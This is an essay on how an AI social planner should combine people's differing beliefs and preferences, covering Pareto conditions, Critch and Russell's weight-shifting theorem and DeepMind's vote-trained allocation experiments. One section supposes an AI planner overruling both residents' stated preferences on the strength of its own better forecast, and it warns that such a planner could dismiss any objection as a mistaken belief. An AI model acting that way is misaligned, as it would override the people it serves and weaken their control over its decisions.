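Mongin describes a case in which everyone agrees on a probability and is badly wrong. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Ana and Ben each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. The planner then asks each for the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even (zero or two). Both say 10%, because each drew a white ball and knows the other had a 10% chance of doing the same. Since both drew white, the number is certain to be even.

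Somebody who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%, since the other ball was probably black too. An answer of 10% therefore means that the person drew a white ball. Two such answers mean that both balls are white, so the number of white balls is certainly even. Any average of the two answers is still 10%, and a planner that relied on it would bet everyone's money on an odd number.

The restricted Pareto condition also fails here, because Ana and Ben agree on the probability. Pivato and Tchouante call this problem complementary ignorance, in which people agree only because each lacks what the others know. They add that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool their information.

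Averaging also has the problem that the planner's belief can depend on whether it averages before or after seeing new evidence, which it shouldn't. Suppose Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that a treatment works and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. A trial then gives a result that is four times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. If the planner averages first, it starts at 50% and moves to 80%. If Ana and Ben update first, they reach 94% and 50%, which average 72%. A weighted geometric average, which Dietrich proposed in 2021, gives 80% in either order, but it wouldn't help with the urn.

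Pivato and Tchouante see no reason for one theorem to settle both how much each person's welfare should count, which is an ethical question, and what the planner should believe, which is a question about evidence. They apply a Pareto condition only to plans that depend on nearly objective chances. For example, people with very different beliefs will all put the chance that a distant decimal digit of some measurement is even at close to 50%. Under this condition, the planner must still maximise a weighted sum of utilities, but the condition does not determine how it forms its beliefs.

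### Which agreements should still count?

Most real plans are not lotteries in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's sense, because people disagree at least slightly about what the plans will lead to. A planner that ignored people's agreement on all such plans would lose a lot of useful information, so other economists have looked for tests that reject the duel but accept ordinary deals.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, set two conditions for calling a change an improvement. Everyone it affects must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one set of probabilities under which they would all prefer it. Suppose Ann and Bill each stake a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at 2/3 and Bill at 1/3, so each expects to end up with about $1.33. The bet fails the second condition, because Ann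 gains only if the probability is above ½ and Bill only if it is below ½. To check the second condition, the planner needs to know people's utilities but not their actual beliefs.

A start-up can pass even when its founder and investor disagree about its chance of success. In an example from *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013), Agnes has an idea for a company that needs $1 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds. She puts the chance of success at 90% but won't risk her own savings. Barry, an investor, puts it at 30%. He provides the money for half the profit, so he gains $4.5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. The deal is good for Barry whenever the chance is above about 18%, and Agnes can't lose money, so both would still want the deal if they shared either person's belief.

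Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start from a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure the filling was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it wasn't. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each man expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35.

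Under the belief-neutral criterion, a planner rejects a plan if it is worse than an alternative under every reasonable belief. In the basic version, the reasonable beliefs are people's own beliefs and all weighted averages of them. Suppose two people want to make a $100 bet that would destroy a $50 pillow. Under any of these beliefs, the $100 only changes hands and the pair lose the pillow, so a planner that gives both people equal weight can reject the bet without knowing who is right.

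However, the criterion often gives no answer. Suppose Bob had been 90% sure the pillow was poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow would gain society $100 instead of losing it $50. The bet would then be worth $85 in total by Bob's belief and −$35 by Joe's, so the planner couldn't rank it.

Antoine Billot and Xiangyu Qu proposed a third test, the belief-proof Pareto condition, in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (2021). It counts unanimous preferences only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. They proved that the condition is equivalent to averaging utilities and beliefs separately, as in the 2004 theorem.

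This test can be stricter than the no-betting one, as a variant of the start-up example from Gayer and colleagues shows. Ada will have to work 16 hours a day for three years, which costs her the equivalent of $3 million, and Babbage provides the money on the same terms as Barry. Using her own belief of 90%, she expects to gain 0.9 × 4.5 − 3 = $1.05 million. Using Babbage's belief of 30%, she would expect to lose $1.65 million. If both beliefs are reasonable, she would agree to the deal under only one of them.

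| Plan | Ordinary Pareto principle | No-betting Pareto | Unanimous under each person's belief | Belief-neutral, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The duel | Better | Not an improvement | No | Worse |
| The pillow bet | Better | Not an improvement | No | Worse |
| Agnes and Barry | Better | Improvement | Yes | Better |
| Ada and Babbage | Better | Improvement | No | No ranking |

Ada's case shows why the choice of test matters. Babbage profits from her hard work but privately thinks she is making a mistake. Gayer and colleagues imagine him admitting that he would advise his own daughter against doing the same. The planner can still approve the arrangement under the no-betting test, because Ada might be right.

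The tests also differ in whether they allow beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose Abigail is certain that one state of the world will occur and Bart is certain of another. Each has 2 units of income. A joint investment would pay 3 to Abigail and nothing to Bart in her state, 3 to Bart and nothing to Abigail in his, and 4 to each of them in a third state that both consider impossible. If all three states were equally likely, each person would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the investment passes the no-betting test. But it lowers their total income from 4 to 3 under every average of their actual beliefs.

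Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler defend their broad range of beliefs by arguing that once we know somebody is wrong, we can't rule out that everyone is. That is true, as the urn illustrates, but it seems odd to approve a deal between two people who each expect the other to lose money, only because of a state that neither takes seriously. A planner with some evidence about the third state could do better than either test.

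### Planners that fear their beliefs are wrong

An AI planner might try to be cautious by considering many beliefs instead of one. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a planner that keeps a set of weighted averages of people's beliefs and judges each plan by the average under which it does worst.

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) finds that such caution can lead a planner to use one person's belief instead of an average. The planner in the paper worries that people's beliefs are distorted. It may adopt any set of beliefs drawn from people's own beliefs and averages of them. It judges a plan by how badly the plan could do, giving less weight to possibilities further from that set, and it picks the set under which the best plan gives the highest welfare. Mudekereza proves that this set always contains just one belief, which is one person's own.

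To see why, suppose in a simplified case that night opening gives a total utility of 10 if attendance is good and 0 if it is poor, while the current hours give 5. Ana puts the chance of good attendance at 80%, and Ben puts it at 20%.

| Belief the planner adopts | Chance of good attendance | Expected utility of night opening | Expected utility of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 80% | 8 | 8 |
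| The average | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Ben's | 20% | 2 | 5 |

Keeping more than one belief can lower the worst-case expected utility but can't raise it, so the planner keeps only one. An average of people's beliefs can't give a higher expected utility than the best of those beliefs, which is Ana's, so the planner uses hers. Forcing the planner to keep all the averages doesn't help either, because any given plan's expected utility under an average lies between its values under people's own beliefs. The worst case therefore always comes from somebody's own belief, and including the averages doesn't change it.

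The result depends heavily on how this planner selects its beliefs. It chooses Ana's because they imply the most welfare, which looks more like wishful thinking than protection against error. A planner that chose beliefs by how well they had predicted past attendance wouldn't have this problem. But the theorem is a useful warning to anyone who builds a system that optimizes both its forecasts and its plans for the same score.

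Mudekereza also finds that averaging becomes possible again when people have sufficiently different tastes and each considers a range of beliefs plausible. If Ana accepts any probability from 20% to 50% and Ben accepts any from 50% to 80%, 50% is the only one they both accept, and the planner can adopt it while respecting both.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people regard some beliefs as more plausible than others instead of just accepting or rejecting each one. If people's tastes are diverse enough, a planner that obeys the Pareto principle can give everyone's utilities a positive weight only if there is a belief that they all consider most plausible. Suppose Ana thinks the most plausible probability of an event is 50%, Ben thinks it is 51%, and each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. The planner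 still has to give one person's utilities no weight.

Almost no real group would meet this condition. Ignoring someone over a difference of one percentage point is absurd, so the result seems to be another reason to weaken the Pareto principle.

Even identical beliefs don't always prevent spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians who compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. The reform gives the first politician 30 in one state of the world and −70 in another, and gives the second politician the reverse. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% acceptable for the first state. At 80%, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, and at 20% the second expects the same. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, even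 though the reform gives them a combined payoff of −40 in either state. A planner that declined to favour the status quo because both politicians hesitate would repeat the duellists' mistake.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule a belief?

All these repairs treat beliefs and tastes differently. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler justify this by saying that tastes cannot be wrong. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, an observer has no reason to talk them out of trading. If they trade because they disagree about the price of oil, at least one of them is mistaken, and new information could change that person's mind. Gayer and colleagues give the example of a man who pays $100 for a ring. The sale is fine if he finds the ring beautiful, but it looks like a swindle if he thinks it lets him see the future and the seller knows it doesn't.

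Critics of paternalism can reply that people are entitled to act on their own view of the world, even a mistaken one. This reply is strong when a planner wants to stop people from doing something with their own money or time. It is weaker when the planner has to choose for a whole group, as with the clinic's hours, because the decision has to rest on someone's beliefs and no one is entitled to have their forecast treated as correct.

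Beliefs are also harder to separate from tastes than the fruit example suggests. If Alice prefers apples because she thinks they are healthier, her taste depends on a belief. Mongin reports a similar criticism of economists who accept unanimity about outcomes but not about uncertain plans. The criticism is that an outcome, such as having a laptop, is also a bundle of uncertain results, so the planner has no natural place to draw the line between outcomes and uncertain plans. He adds that unanimity can be spurious even without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first result and the other wants only the second. Both groups support the bridge because each accepts the result it dislikes to get the one it wants.

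This last case is less convincing than the duel. Both groups know what they will get, and each will be satisfied with it on balance. Compromises are usually like this, so a planner that refused to respect such agreements would have to reject most compromises.

Even if beliefs can be mistaken, somebody must judge which ones are reasonable, and Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that a planner often knows the truth no better than the people it serves. Under their criterion, the planner only has to be sure that some people are wrong, which arithmetic can sometimes show. Suppose 100 motorists all know that 5 of them will have an accident this year, but each puts their own risk at 1%. Their individual estimates should add up to 5 but add up to only 1. The planner can then defend a seat-belt law without knowing which drivers are overconfident.

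The planner still has to judge which beliefs are reasonable when someone holds an extreme one. If one patient in 100 is certain that night opening will spread a deadly disease, a planner that counts every belief as reasonable can't conclude that night opening is better, however strong the case for it. If the planner leaves that patient's belief out, it needs grounds for judging the belief unreasonable. Planners can be biased too, and Mudekereza cites experimental evidence that policy professionals have biased beliefs.

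### When the AI planner predicts better than the people it serves

Each repair so far relies on what people believe or might believe. None of them deals with a mistake that everyone shares, and an AI planner with good data may well discover one.

In the earlier example, two residents preferred the clinic's present hours to night opening. The present hours were worth 5 to each of them. Night opening was worth 4 to the first resident regardless of attendance, and to the second it was worth 8 if attendance was good and 2 if it was poor. Suppose both residents put the chance of good attendance at 20%, but the planner has studied similar clinics and puts it at 70%.

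| Chance of good attendance | First resident's expected utility from night opening | Second resident's | Total | Total with present hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the residents) | 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 70% (the planner) | 4 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 10 |

The residents agree on the facts and both prefer the present hours, so under every test above, the planner should keep those hours. A planner that combines the residents' utilities with its own forecast opens at night, even though both residents prefer otherwise. Economists of what Mongin calls the ex post school favour this combination, but he complains that they never say where the planner's probabilities should come from. A forecaster with a good record would provide a source.

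The case for using the better forecast is that it serves the second resident's own goals. He wants a night clinic that people use, and the planner has good reason to think he would get one. Using his 20% estimate instead would hold him to a mistake he would want corrected.

But night opening has the higher total only if the chance of good attendance is above 2/3, so a planner that was wrong by just four percentage points would have overruled both residents without raising the total. People may also know things the planner doesn't, such as whether they would really go out at midnight for an appointment. And their beliefs can affect the result, since patients who expect an empty clinic may stay at home. The planner therefore has to predict what people will do given their beliefs, even when it thinks those beliefs are wrong.

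A planner with the power to correct beliefs could misuse it by dismissing any objection as a mistaken forecast and proceeding anyway. One protection is to tell people the forecast and the evidence before asking what they want. If the second resident accepts the 70%, he changes his vote, and the planner faces an open conflict between the two residents' goals. A second protection is to publish forecasts and compare them with what happens, although a single clinic filling up is weak evidence about whether 70% was right.

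### What happens to a minority that is right?

Suppose the 90 day workers put the chance of good attendance at 20%, which is roughly what anyone would guess from the clinic's past. The ten night workers have talked to their colleagues and put it at 90%. If everyone's belief has equal weight, the planner's belief is:

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%

The night workers have learned something that ought to convince anybody. It moved them from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 9 to 1, and the day workers would also have reached 90% if they had heard it and trusted it. Averaging the two groups' beliefs gives 27%, which nobody would believe after a proper conversation. The figure is so low because averaging counts the night workers' evidence as one more opinion, weighted by their numbers.

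Sometimes the right probability lies outside the range of everyone's beliefs. Suppose two people both put the chance of good attendance at 20%, and each then finds a separate clue that is four times as likely if attendance will be good. Each moves to 50%, so their average is also 50%, but someone who knew both clues would be at 80%. Under the basic belief-neutral criterion, a planner considers only averages of people's beliefs, so it would never consider 80%.

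Giving the minority more weight won't always help, because minorities can also be wrong. If the ten night workers had only heard a rumour, 27% would already be too high. A planner can weight people by how well they have predicted similar things before, but it often won't have that record for a new service or a small group.

A planner should therefore treat a minority's beliefs differently from its goals. The night workers' need for appointments counts whether or not they can argue for it, and ten people's needs deserve ten people's weight, or perhaps more. The planner should weight their forecast by the evidence behind it, which could mean relying on it entirely or ignoring it. An AI planner can't judge that evidence from votes or ratings alone, so it has to ask people why they expect what they do.

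## Should a planner let people bet on their disagreements?

The tests above disregard agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) instead keeps the full Pareto principle and lets each person judge by their own beliefs. It proves that an AI system serving several people would then have to settle bets between them.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

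In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Before the cake arrives, they have to agree on the robot's policy, meaning its rule for responding to what it sees.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs | Expected utility of each at even odds |
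|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Give the whole cake to whoever was right | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 15 |

Both of them prefer to bet the cake on its colour.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Once the robot sees the cake, its colour doesn't affect anyone's utility, so the robot ranks the possible divisions the same way whether the cake is red or green. It always gives Alice the whole cake if she has more than 2/3 of the total weight, always gives it to Bob if she has less than 1/3, and always splits it if her weight is in between. At exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything ties with splitting, so the robot could let the colour break the tie, but it would still never give Bob a whole cake.

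### Why the weights have to change

Critch and Russell's Pareto-optimal control theorem covers systems that make a series of observations and decisions. If such a system's policy is Pareto-optimal, there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ for which it always chooses the action that maximises:

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(utility) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(utility)

P₁(observations) is the probability that the first person's original beliefs assigned to all the system's observations so far, taking the system's own actions as given. E₁(utility) is the utility she would expect from the action after updating her beliefs on those observations. The other two terms are the same quantities for the second person. The system therefore judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each person's weight by how well their original beliefs predicted the observations.

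Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

The proof has three steps:

1. Plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility by her beliefs on one axis and Bob's by his on the other. Because the system can choose between policies at random before it starts, these points form a shape without dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper-right edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂.
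2. Now imagine a single decision-maker who thinks that a coin toss has settled what the world is like. With probability w₁, Alice's beliefs describe the world and her utilities are the ones that count. Otherwise, Bob's do. This decision-maker's expected utility is the same weighted sum, so the best policy for her is the one from step 1.
3. As she makes observations, she updates the odds that she is in Alice's world by Bayes' rule, which multiplies them by P₁(observations) / P₂(observations). A plan that was best at the start remains best at each later point, given what she has seen, so her later choices use the updated weights.

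If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's. The theorem also holds for more than two people.

It doesn't contradict the impossibility results about combining beliefs and utilities, because those results require the planner to use one set of probabilities for everybody. The imaginary decision-maker in step 2 instead links each person's account of the facts to that person's goals, so evidence that Alice was right about the world also counts in favour of what Alice wants. Critch (2017) acknowledges in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that people often consider it an error to mix "is" and "ought" this way.

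The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a system that serves only one person is also Pareto-optimal, so people would still have to bargain over those weights.

### How quickly can someone lose influence?

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and the robot makes two observations that Alice thought were each nine times as likely as Bob thought they were, the weights become 81 to 1 in Alice's favor. After a third such observation, they become 729 to 1.

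Small disagreements have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a system records every day whether some event happens, and Alice puts the daily chance at 60% while Bob puts it at 50%. If it happens on 60 of the first 100 days, the weights are about 7.5 to 1 in Alice's favour. After a year at that rate, the weights are more than 1,500 to 1, so the system gives Bob almost no weight even though his forecasts were only ten percentage points off.

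In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this process in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid with two goals, one for each of the people it served. The first person believed that the agent's moves always worked, and the second believed that each move had a 20% chance of failing. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second person's goal. Every successful move raised the first person's relative weight by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards the first person's goal.

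The researchers put the agent in a world where moves could fail, and its first move failed. The first person had considered that impossible, so his weight fell to zero at once. No later observation could restore it, because zero times anything is zero.

Economists had found a similar pattern in markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, whether a consumer survives in the economy over the long run depends only on people's beliefs and on how much they value the future compared with the present.

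### The bet fails the no-betting test

A deal passes the no-betting test if Alice and Bob would both still want it under some shared belief. Suppose they agreed that the chance of red is p. Alice would prefer the bet to an equal split if 30p is greater than 20, so p would have to be above 2/3. Bob would prefer it if 30(1 − p) is greater than 20, so p would have to be below 1/3. No shared belief meets both conditions, so the bet fails the test. If p were 1/2, for example, each would expect 15 from the bet, which is less than the 20 each would get from an equal split.

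Gilboa and colleagues extend this result beyond cakes. They define a bet as a trade in which everyone involved starts with something that doesn't depend on the uncertain event, as half a cake doesn't depend on the cake's colour. They prove that if people are dividing a single good and don't enjoy risk for its own sake, no bet can pass the test.

Agreeing to a trade of this kind also exposes people to exploitation. Anyone who knows Alice's and Bob's utilities and the robot's policy can work out that Alice puts the chance of red above 2/3 and Bob puts it below 1/3. A bookmaker could then charge Alice 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the cake is red, and charge Bob 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is green. Both would expect to profit, but the bookmaker would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whatever the color. A company running a shared AI system would be well placed to do the same.

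### The case for letting people bet

Alice and Bob both know what they are agreeing to, and each expects to do better by betting than by splitting the cake. If the planner refuses the bet, it gives both of them less than they expected to get, to protect them from a risk that each wants to take.

Critch gave a more practical reason in an interview with Filan (2020). People share a system only if they expect more from it than from their best alternative. If Alice expected a utility of 23 from buying her own robot, she would turn down a shared robot that splits the cake but accept one that settles the bet. A system that uses every mutually attractive bet has the best chance of keeping everyone willing to share it.

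Critch and Russell are concerned with larger cases than the cake example. Two countries that can't agree on a shared AI system might each build their own and race to finish first, which would leave both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch and Russell also mention an office assistant controlled by a whole team and a security system shared by several companies or nations.

The argument about racing is the strongest one for betting, because failing to agree would harm far more people than just the two parties. However, it supports betting only where people might otherwise act separately. The clinic's night workers can't threaten to build their own clinic, so a planner doesn't need to offer them a bet to keep them from leaving.

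Filan suggested in the interview that people already accept institutions that reward better forecasts, such as the stock market. Critch, who used to work in finance, replied that not everyone accepts them. He mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests and worried about a world in which the 1% of people who predict best accumulate most of the resources. He granted that the market gives people a reason to predict well, and said he wouldn't abolish it.

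### Losing a clinic because of the weather

The most serious objection to betting is that it makes people's claims on a resource depend on their skill at forecasting. In the clinic example, the weighted sum is highest for plan A (day hours only) if the ratio of a night worker's weight to a day worker's is below 1.8, for plan B (some night hours) if it is between 1.8 and 27, and for plan C (an even split) if it is above 27.

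Suppose the two groups agree on starting weights of 1 for each day worker and 9 for each night worker. The planner will watch the weather for three weeks and then set the clinic's hours for the year. The weather has nothing to do with the clinic, but the day workers put the chance of a wet week at 2/3 and the night workers put it at 1/3, whatever the weather was the week before. Each wet week therefore halves the night workers' relative weight, and each dry week doubles it.

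| Weather over three weeks | Night worker's final weight | Plan chosen | Probability, according to day workers | Probability, according to night workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wet | 1.125 | A | 30% | 4% |
| Mixed | 4.5 or 18 | B | 67% | 67% |
| All dry | 72 | C | 4% | 30% |

Both groups prefer this policy to having plan B for certain, because by their own beliefs day workers expect about 9.19 instead of 9, and night workers about 5.11 instead of 5. But if wet and dry weeks are in fact equally likely, day workers can expect only 8.75 and night workers 4.5. And after three wet weeks, the night workers have no clinic for a year, although they need appointments as much as before.

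The theorem also gives each person a single weight for all purposes. Someone who predicts the weather badly loses influence over every later decision, including decisions about her own health, which she may understand better than anyone. The change in weights depends only on how people's forecasts compare, so the better of two poor forecasters still gains influence.

This penalizes people for things that have little to do with how much they need or deserve. A group with less schooling, less free time or worse access to information will usually predict less accurately, and it may well be the group that needs the service most. Critch has similar doubts. He told Filan that he doesn't see the theorem as a guide to what people should do, called it "simultaneously a negative result", and described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness that he didn't know how to resolve.

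One reviewer made a related criticism in the 2018 reviews that NIPS, a machine-learning conference, published alongside the paper by Desai and colleagues. The reviewer called the work "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality here, since they often prefer a fairer outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

### Will the losers keep to the deal?

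Both sides want a bet only before they know who has won. Critch and Russell add the condition that people remain willing to uphold the contract after their bets are settled.

To see how this would feel to the losing side, Desai and colleagues estimated how much reward the loser still expected at each point in the simulation, given his own beliefs and the agent's current weights. In the world where moves always worked, the second person's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then fell sharply. In the other world, the first person knew after one failed move that the agent would never reach his goal. Desai and colleagues note that people in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

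The case for betting is weaker if the loser can leave. If a country would abandon a shared AI system once its weight fell too far, its partner should expect that and value the system less. A country that can't leave may have to live for a long time under a powerful system that no longer serves it, whereas Bob gets another chance with the next cake if he and Alice start again with equal weights.

### Did everyone really agree?

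Consent matters most when people choose a bet themselves and understand the stakes. Few people served by a public AI planner would be in that position. Critch told Filan that the worst plausible use of his formula would be to run it unchanged, with people "unwittingly signed on" to a system that looked good to all of them because some had mistaken beliefs. Others, such as children, future patients and anyone whose government or employer made the agreement, would have no say.

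The theorem also assumes that each person knows what the others believe and still disagrees after taking that into account. This matters when one person is better informed. If Bob had already looked inside the cake box, his confidence that the cake is green would be strong evidence, and Alice would no longer want to bet if she knew he had looked. In Critch's example, a podcast guest agrees to record with software he thinks will protect his privacy, while the host knows it won't, so the guest has in effect lost a bet he didn't know he was making.

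Real disagreements rarely meet this condition. Critch himself told Filan that people who still disagree after a long discussion are probably both wrong about what they disagree on, for example because they use a word like "distress" differently. A planner therefore has good reason to distrust apparent bets between the people it serves.

A planner could ask people to share their information before letting them bet. If a conversation moved Alice's probability of red to 60% and Bob's to 40%, the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, and both would rather split the cake. Critch suggests a person with useful information could trade it for a larger starting weight, which would give them a reason to reveal it.

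### Would people report their beliefs honestly?

A planner would normally have to ask people what they believe. Another NIPS reviewer liked that the theorem seemed to remove any reason to lie, since people gain influence by describing the world accurately. Critch, however, listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems.

The cake example supports Critch. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob is honest, and Alice claims that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.1, so she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9. Splitting the cake scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, while giving Bob everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, so she gets half.

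Alice has insured herself at Bob's expense by pretending to be less sure than she is. She now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real beliefs, instead of 27. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is worse for him than an equal split.

### Could people bet something other than their influence?

There has been little further work on the theorem. Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers had become interested in it but no group had taken it up. Some of the replies look for less harsh versions of the theorem.

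*Complete Class*, a 2018 essay on the foundations of decision theory, compares Critch's theorem with futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Futarchy's motto is "vote on values, but bet beliefs". People who bet badly lose money, but they keep an equal vote on what the government should aim for. Under Critch's theorem, people bet their votes. The essay notes that this is better for everyone according to their own initial beliefs, but calls it "rather harsh".

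It also suggests that sensible people wouldn't bet everything they had, which is true up to a point. If half a cake were worth 28 to Alice and Bob instead of 20, the bet would still be worth 27, so they would split the cake. But suppose the robot first makes two observations about which they disagree just as strongly, gives the whole cake to anyone who was right both times, and otherwise splits it. Each then expects 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 28 = 29.34, so both again prefer to risk everything. Caution about losing protects people less as the number of their disagreements grows, because each becomes more certain that the other will lose.

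The later essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* treats the shifting weights as a kind of payment between the people the system serves. It suggests replacing the weighted sum with a form of bargaining that starts from what each person would get without a deal. This could make the starting point fairer, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the betting. For example, if Alice and Bob would both get nothing without a deal, maximising the product of their expected utilities still favours the bet, because the product is 27 × 27 = 729 with the bet and 20 × 20 = 400 without it.

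Guaranteeing each group a minimum limits the damage more directly. Suppose the clinic must guarantee night workers an average of 2.5, so after three wet weeks it alternates between plans A and B instead of using plan A every week. Both groups, judging by their own beliefs, still prefer the bet to plan B. The night workers can no longer lose everything, although at even odds both groups still do worse than under plan B.

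Planners can also decline to settle some bets. *A case for incomplete markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2018) explores how society might benefit from restricting trade that people want only because their beliefs differ. Declining such bets seems the best policy for a public service such as the clinic. If the planner keeps the day workers' and night workers' weights fixed, nobody's medical care depends on the rain, and the workers lose little because they can still bet money on the weather.

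## How do AI planners divide resources in experiments?

Researchers have trained AI planners on a chosen objective and tested them on people playing for real money. They have also asked general-purpose language models to divide things fairly, without defining fairness for them.

### A planner trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind trained a planner to divide money in whatever way would win the most votes. Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one of them (the "head" player) receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the planner shares it out.

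The planner competed against three fixed rules. Suppose the head player puts in 4 of her 10 coins, and the other three players each put in the 2 coins they have. They contribute 10 coins in total, so the fund is 10 × 1.6 = 16 coins.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Head player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4 | 4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to the coins each player put in | 6.4 | 3.2 |
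| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under an equal split, a player gets back only 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, so contributions dwindle. The libertarian rule rewards contributing but preserves the initial inequality. In this example, the liberal egalitarian rule always gives the head player back less than she contributes, so she does best by keeping her coins.

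The training had three steps:

1. The researchers recorded people playing the game and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted.
2. They trained the planner on these simulated players, rewarding it for each vote it won.
3. They tested the planner on new people, added the new data to the simulation and repeated the process.

In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the planner and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The planner won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its share against the liberal egalitarian rule fell to 47.4% when the head player had five times as many coins as the others, which is too close to 50% to tell which rule people preferred.

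The planner had learned a stricter version of the liberal egalitarian rule. It rewarded people for the fraction of their own coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. The researchers also trained 61 former players as referees to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3% of new players preferred the planner. The referees gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

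### What does a majority vote mean for the losing side?

Even when the planner won, between a third and almost half of the players preferred the other rule. The planner's training didn't account for how much these players lost, because votes don't measure how strongly people feel. Since three of the four players in every group were poorer, a rule that took as much as possible from the head player might have seemed sure to win.

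Koster and colleagues trained a second planner on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this planner paid mainly the three poorer players. In games with real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2% of people preferred the original planner.

The head player was safe because the others needed her money. She started with 10 of the 16 coins, and the other three players had 2 each. The clinic's night workers have no such power, because day workers lose nothing if the night workers stay away. A planner trained to win votes there would therefore pick plan A (day hours only).

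Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce a "tyranny of the majority", and suggest adding protections for minorities, like those in law, to the planner's objective. They consider the problem less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. For the same reason, we can't learn from the game how a vote-seeking planner would treat a disadvantaged minority.

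The experiment's voting method gave the minority a better chance of getting the rule it preferred than a majority vote would have. If three of the four players voted for the planner, the group had a 75% chance of playing the last rounds under it and a 25% chance of playing under the rival rule. This method is random dictatorship, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

### A planner trained only on the total

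A follow-up paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), replaced votes with a utilitarian target, the total amount that players took home. Four players depend on a shared pool that starts at 200 units and can't grow beyond that. In each round the planner hands out units from the pool, and each player keeps some and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. The pool therefore shrinks unless players return at least about 71% (1 / 1.4) of what they receive.

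This target does not favour equality. The planner could give all 200 units to one player, who could return 143 and keep 57 every round without shrinking the pool. Four players who shared the units equally and returned the same fraction would also keep 57 in total.

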